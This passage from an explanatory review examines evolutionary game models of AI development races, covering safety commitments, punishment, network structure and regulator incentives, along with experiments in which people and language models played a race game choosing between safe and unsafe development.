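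Uncommitted safe developers succeed when the risk is high, even though committers play UNSAFE against them and win the prize. At that level of risk, winning by playing UNSAFE is too dangerous to be worthwhile, just as it was for a lone unsafe developer in the compliance zone.

Punishment is still necessary to deal with false committers, who would otherwise beat every honest signatory to the prize. Han and colleagues also model a version in which an outside institution does the punishing, so that punishing no longer sets honest developers back and committers who punish are no longer needed. For this version, they report the total amount of unsafe development but not which strategy prevails at each level of risk. As with peer punishment, unsafe development fell in the dilemma zone and risk-taking survived in the innovation zone.

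Slowing false committers by 0.5 worked less well than slowing them by 1. If the institution acts only after the first UNSAFE round, as a peer does, a slowdown of 0.5 reduces a false committer to the honest developer's speed, but the false committer stays half a step ahead and still wins.

### Whether the promises would hold

In the model, a partner notices a broken promise after one round. Suppose instead that the partner notices in some races and never in the others. With efficient punishment, committers who punish are risk-dominant over false committers if they catch the cheat in at least 31% of races at a setback risk of 0.6, or at least 54% at a risk of 0.4. So monitoring can be imperfect, but it has to be good where the temptation to cheat is strong. With inefficient punishment, even certain detection is not enough unless the risk exceeds about 0.6.

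Finding a sanction that works may be harder. In these examples, a punished developer loses two thirds of its speed for the rest of the race. The voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies made to the White House in July 2023 had no comparable penalty. Experts were already warning that the agreement lacked strong enforcement, according to Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023).

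Courts might impose a penalty. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments often become industry best practice, which can then form the basis of negligence lawsuits. But damages usually come after the harm, and a developer who has won a large enough prize may be able to afford them.

The Next Web reported in November 2026 that in February Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. No partner was bound by the same promise and no sanction was attached, so the commitments lacked both of the things that make a promise hold in the model.

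Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could enforce safety agreements, though they expect a global race to need an international institution. They also compare AI with vaccines, which a company can't sell until the authorities approve them. Skipping precautions is a poor way to win a vaccine race, because the prize depends on evidence of safety. Most AI developers, by contrast, can release a product and collect the prize immediately. Requiring approval before release would prevent this without relying on voluntary commitments, but the model does not include such a requirement.

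The agreements are also between only two developers, and Han and colleagues leave larger groups to future work. If one of five developers refused an agreement, the other four would have to either drop their precautions too or keep their promise and lose the prize to the one that refused.

### Unequal networks

In all these models, every developer is equally likely to race against any other and to copy it. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022), which Han, Pereira and Lenaerts co-authored, instead places developers on a network, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. The model includes only developers that are always safe or always unsafe, with no punishments, rewards or promises.

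Cimpeanu and colleagues compared a population of 100 developers in which everyone meets everyone with a square grid of 1,024 developers, each with four neighbours. They then built scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, in which the average developer also has about four links but a few hubs have many more. In one type of scale-free network, two neighbours of the same developer are often neighbours of each other. For each setting on the scale-free networks, they averaged 250 runs, 25 on each of ten networks.

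The grid gave almost the same results as the fully mixed population. On the scale-free networks, safe development spread at much lower levels of risk, especially where neighbours were often linked to each other. This shrank but did not eliminate the part of the dilemma zone that needs regulation. Near the zone's lower edge, unequal connections did little to promote safe development.

The early-race payoffs may explain why hubs matter. A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs across all its races, so a hub with 40 links usually earns far more than a neighbour with four, and the neighbour copies it. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe hub with 40 safe neighbours earns about 2,440, but its total falls to 1,232 as they copy it. A safe hub with half its neighbours safe earns about 1,030, which is still four times what a neighbour with four links can earn, and its total rises to 2,040 as the remaining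 neighbours copy it. Safe hubs therefore tend to do better in the long run. At a risk of 0.4, their advantage is much smaller, because an unsafe hub still earns 1,848 after its neighbours have copied it.

The effect depends on adding up each developer's payoffs across its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided this total by the developer's number of links, which they interpret as a cost of maintaining each link, the scale-free networks behaved much like the grid.

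Next, Cimpeanu and colleagues made developers permanently safe one at a time, starting with the best connected, regardless of what those developers earned. At a risk of 0.5, in the dilemma zone, safety rose sharply as they converted the hubs, then levelled off soon after they moved on to less connected developers. At a risk of 0.1, in the innovation zone, risk-taking declined much more gradually. They concluded that a regulator who is unsure of the risk could focus on a small, well-connected minority and do little damage to innovation.

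Cimpeanu and colleagues couldn't fully resolve the dilemma by converting only a tenth of the hubs. Giving these hubs extra speed helped only slightly, as did raising their payoffs by 10 million so that their neighbours would always copy them. In the fully mixed population, making a tenth of all developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

Late races were much more sensitive. Their hubs tended to be unsafe, even at levels of risk where safety would have left everyone better off. Yet making only the largest hub permanently safe, one developer out of 1,000, was usually enough to make the whole population safe. In the model, this change is a success at a risk of 0.3 but stifles innovation at 0.1.

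The race between the leading AI companies probably resembles the fully mixed population more than a scale-free network. A handful of companies all compete with and closely watch one another, so there may be no hub for the rest to copy. The network results seem to fit a broad industry better, where large firms compete in dozens of markets and small firms copy their practices.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also suggest easing the race by making the network more unequal. Basing a policy on their results would be risky, because the benefit largely disappears once each additional link has a cost.

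## 2023–2026: Regulators in the model, and tests with people and language models

The commitment model assumed that an outside institution would punish broken promises, but did not model its incentives to do so. From 2023, Han and newer co-authors gave regulators their own payoffs. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a market in which AI companies must use private regulators licensed by the government. A regulator can pay 1 for good tools, which catch 60% of unsafe companies, or pay nothing and catch none. Companies race much as in the 2020 paper, but they can also adopt a strategy of being safe only when their regulator has good tools.

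Bounties for catching unsafe companies fail in this model because companies behave well under a good regulator, which then has nobody to catch and stops paying for its tools. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, a good regulator keeps 0.2 after costs if its companies are safe, while a poor one whose companies take advantage of it keeps nothing. The scheme reduced unsafe development in the dilemma zone, with much less over-regulation than direct government inspection. But the government needs much of the expertise it is trying to buy in order to find out what the regulators missed.

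Connecticut is about to pilot private certification of AI companies, with up to five certifiers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that developers would typically choose and pay their certifier, an incentive that neither payment scheme in the model includes.

In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), Alalawi, Bova and colleagues added users, who decide whether to adopt an AI system. In their basic model, enforcing the rules costs a regulator money and earns it nothing, so enforcement dies out however large the fines are. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers can produce cycles of enforcement and neglect. Enforcement can last if users adopt only systems whose regulator has a good reputation, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. With funding set at 4, this worked when enforcement cost 0.5 but failed when it cost 5. In a later model, *Trust or Check?*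 (2026), companies shift more risk onto users when those users trust them completely and stop checking.

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, criticise existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the users, institutions and social pressures around them. They point out that open and proprietary AI models already coexist, and that laboratories can share safety tests or profits. The two regulation models fill only part of this gap, since each includes either users or a race between developers, but not both.

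### People in the race game

All these results depend on an assumed rule for how developers copy each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the race game instead. They recruited players through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed data from 338 of them. Each player ran a company in a single "technological race" against one other person.

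In every round, both players chose SAFE or UNSAFE, with the payoffs already given for b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The instructions gave ten by mistake. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. A player's setback risk was the share of rounds in which they had played UNSAFE, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A setback wiped out everything the player had earned in the race, but only winners and tied players could suffer one.

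UNSAFE play does not shorten this race, so the problem of averaging payoffs per round doesn't arise. Two always-safe players expect 59 points each, and two always-unsafe players expect 68 each before setbacks. The safe pair therefore does better when the maximum risk exceeds 13%. By the risk-dominance test on the same totals, always safe beats always unsafe when that risk exceeds 66%. The experiment's three risk levels fall in the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones.

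Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would influence their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose UNSAFE 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. A winner who played UNSAFE that often at a maximum risk of 90% had about an even chance of losing everything.

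Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% risk level later, after people had behaved differently from the original model. UNSAFE play rose to 64.0% at this level, and the difference from each of the other levels was barely statistically significant. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction.) The lower risk may not have caused the difference, because the three groups took part at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and risk preference.

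### Following the rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that participants made from the second round on. This analysis was exploratory, so its findings need confirming in a new experiment.

People played UNSAFE more often after their rival had done so, and this was the clearest pattern. The coefficient is 0.61 or 0.64 in the two fullest regressions, depending on whether they include the player's first move. For someone who had just played SAFE and was roughly level, a coefficient of 0.61 would raise a 50% chance of playing UNSAFE to 65%. However, the coefficient is only 0.28, just short of significance, in the preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own general level of UNSAFE play. Players in a pair may have come to resemble each other without reacting specifically to the last move.

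People who opened with UNSAFE also played it more later, although this link was only marginally significant in the full regression.

The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The coefficient for each step of lead is −0.30 in the regression that includes the first move (p = 0.048) and −0.24 in the one that doesn't (p = 0.113). A negative number means that players who were ahead played UNSAFE less. These figures apply only after both players have chosen SAFE, and adding the interaction terms gives estimates for the other cases.

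| Own last move / rival's last move | Effect of each step of lead, first move included | First move left out |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE / SAFE | −0.30 | −0.24 |
| SAFE / UNSAFE | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| UNSAFE / SAFE | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| UNSAFE / UNSAFE | +0.21 | +0.25 |

Players who had just played UNSAFE were more likely to play it again when they were ahead, but the lead may not be the cause. Playing UNSAFE puts players ahead, so those who favour it will tend to lead and to keep playing it. The same tendency could be hiding a real effect of falling behind. Even if the estimate of −0.30 is right, being half a step behind would raise a 50% chance of playing UNSAFE only to 54%.

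Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the position effect to a fear of falling behind, but the setback rule could produce it even if players felt no fear. Each UNSAFE round gains a player 1.4 points, which puts the prize at risk for a player who is sure to win but risks nothing for one who is sure to lose. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each UNSAFE round adds ten percentage points to the sure winner's chance of losing more than 100 points. Anyone who understood the rules would therefore take precautions when safely ahead and drop them when hopelessly behind.

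With a maximum risk of 10%, each UNSAFE round adds only about one percentage point to the risk, and the expected loss roughly cancels the gain. So if the rule explains the effect, the effect should be strong at 90% and almost absent at 10%. The published regressions do not test this. A better test would be a new experiment in which losers can suffer setbacks too. Fernández Domingos and Han asked participants to explain their choices afterwards but don't report the answers.

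### A strategy that opens UNSAFE

Many participants opened with UNSAFE and then responded to their rival, which none of the three original strategies does. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a fourth strategy, which they call "conditionally antisocial safe". It plays UNSAFE in the first round and then copies the rival's last move.

Against an always safe rival, this strategy takes a half-step lead in the first round, plays SAFE from then on and wins. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, its setback risk is 10%, so its expected score is about 99 points, compared with 59 for each of two always safe players. Always safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Against an always unsafe rival, or another player using the same strategy, the new strategy plays UNSAFE throughout.

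When selection is strong, always unsafe prevails at a maximum risk of 10%, the new strategy at 60% and conditional safety at 90%. The result at 90% again depends on who can suffer a setback. Against an always unsafe rival, a conditionally safe player loses the prize because it plays safe in the first round, as in the 2019 model, but it stays half a step behind and never faces a setback. The authors write that "deliberately staying behind is safer than winning". The conditionally safe player's expected payoff is 16.6 points, and the winner's is 11.8.

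People behaved quite differently from this version of the model. As reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts UNSAFE rates of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels, but the participants' rates were 64%, 56% and 56%.

Fernández Domingos and Han fixed the mutation rate at 5%, and the model fits best with very weak selection (β = 0.01). At these values, payoffs have only a modest influence on which strategies spread, and random changes keep all four in use. This brings the predicted rates closer to 50%, because the strategies form mirror-image pairs. If all four are equally common and meet at random, exactly half of all moves are UNSAFE. A population choosing strategies at random would therefore come fairly close to the human results, so the fit is weak evidence that people used these four strategies.

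The experiment also provides little evidence about how strategies spread. Each participant played one race and saw only one other person's results, so they had almost no chance to copy the most successful players. The best-fitting β probably reflects how noisy people's choices were, rather than how readily they would imitate each other.

For real laboratories, the most useful result may be that a large personal risk was not enough to make people careful. This may not apply to companies that employ specialists and stand to lose far more than £2. The participants also couldn't negotiate, and they saw exactly what their rival had done in each round, whereas a laboratory often has to guess how much safety work its competitors are doing. The experiment also can't establish that competition causes unsafe development, because it had no comparison group of people developing the technology alone.

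### Language models in the race game

Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, also ran the game with language models. For their main comparison, they had seven models play against copies of themselves, then used 60 records of play from each model and 340 from people.

Over the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite the highest.

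The models also differed in how they responded to the maximum risk. The table gives UNSAFE rates for the five models with published figures at each level. The figures for people leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
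| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano was careful throughout. Claude Opus 5 changed most sharply, playing UNSAFE almost always at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its overall average suggests it rarely played UNSAFE at 60% either. This is the most profitable policy for two identical players choosing between always safe and always unsafe, because being unsafe earns them slightly more at 10% and much less at the higher levels.

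GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but no model matched the variety of human play. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and positions and found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared in human play. Three of these patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's records, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's.

Some of this difference comes from how the comparison was set up. Sixty records from one model are more like one person playing repeatedly than sixty different people, and a model playing against itself meets only one kind of rival. Still, running the same model many times is a poor substitute for a varied group of participants.

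Instructions had a much larger effect on the models than measured risk preferences had on people. In some races, Pham and colleagues told the models that the company's executive was more or less willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the correlation between willingness to gamble and UNSAFE play was −0.015.

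They also ran races with three, four and five players. In the 2020 model, adding developers made unsafe development more likely to spread, but in these races the UNSAFE rate did not rise steadily with group size. It was 16%, 27% and 22% for GPT-5-nano, and 84%, 87% and 84% for GPT-5.4-nano. This is weak evidence against the theory, because each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and the round payoffs and prompts changed with the number of players.

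When the prompt didn't describe the executive, GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the prompt described a bold executive, it played UNSAFE 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied. Pham and colleagues suggest that the leaders were in front because they had often played UNSAFE. The same difficulty affects the human results on position.

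### Whether the models understood the game

Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether a language model can follow a game before they interpret its choices. Their comprehension audit tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that was not among the seven they compared with people.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
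| Recalling the rules | 97.4% |
| Working out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen got the rules right but could not reliably keep track of a race. Its choices also depended on the story used to present the game. It never played UNSAFE when the prompt described a technology race, but with other stories and the same rules, it played UNSAFE up to about 33% of the time.

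These failures are weak evidence about the seven models in the main comparison, several of which are far more capable. Claude Opus 5's response to risk, for example, is hard to explain if the model ignored the payoffs. But Pham and colleagues did not run the full audit on any of the seven, so it is unclear whether GPT-5-nano's caution came from weighing the risk or from a preference for an option labelled SAFE.

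In their 2026 review, Han and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate the decisions of AI laboratories, users and regulators. In the AI race game, a simulated laboratory's behaviour would depend heavily on which model played it and how the prompt described the laboratory's executive. Researchers could use such simulations to find weaknesses in an experiment before paying people to take part, but they can't yet use them to predict how often a real laboratory would skip precautions.
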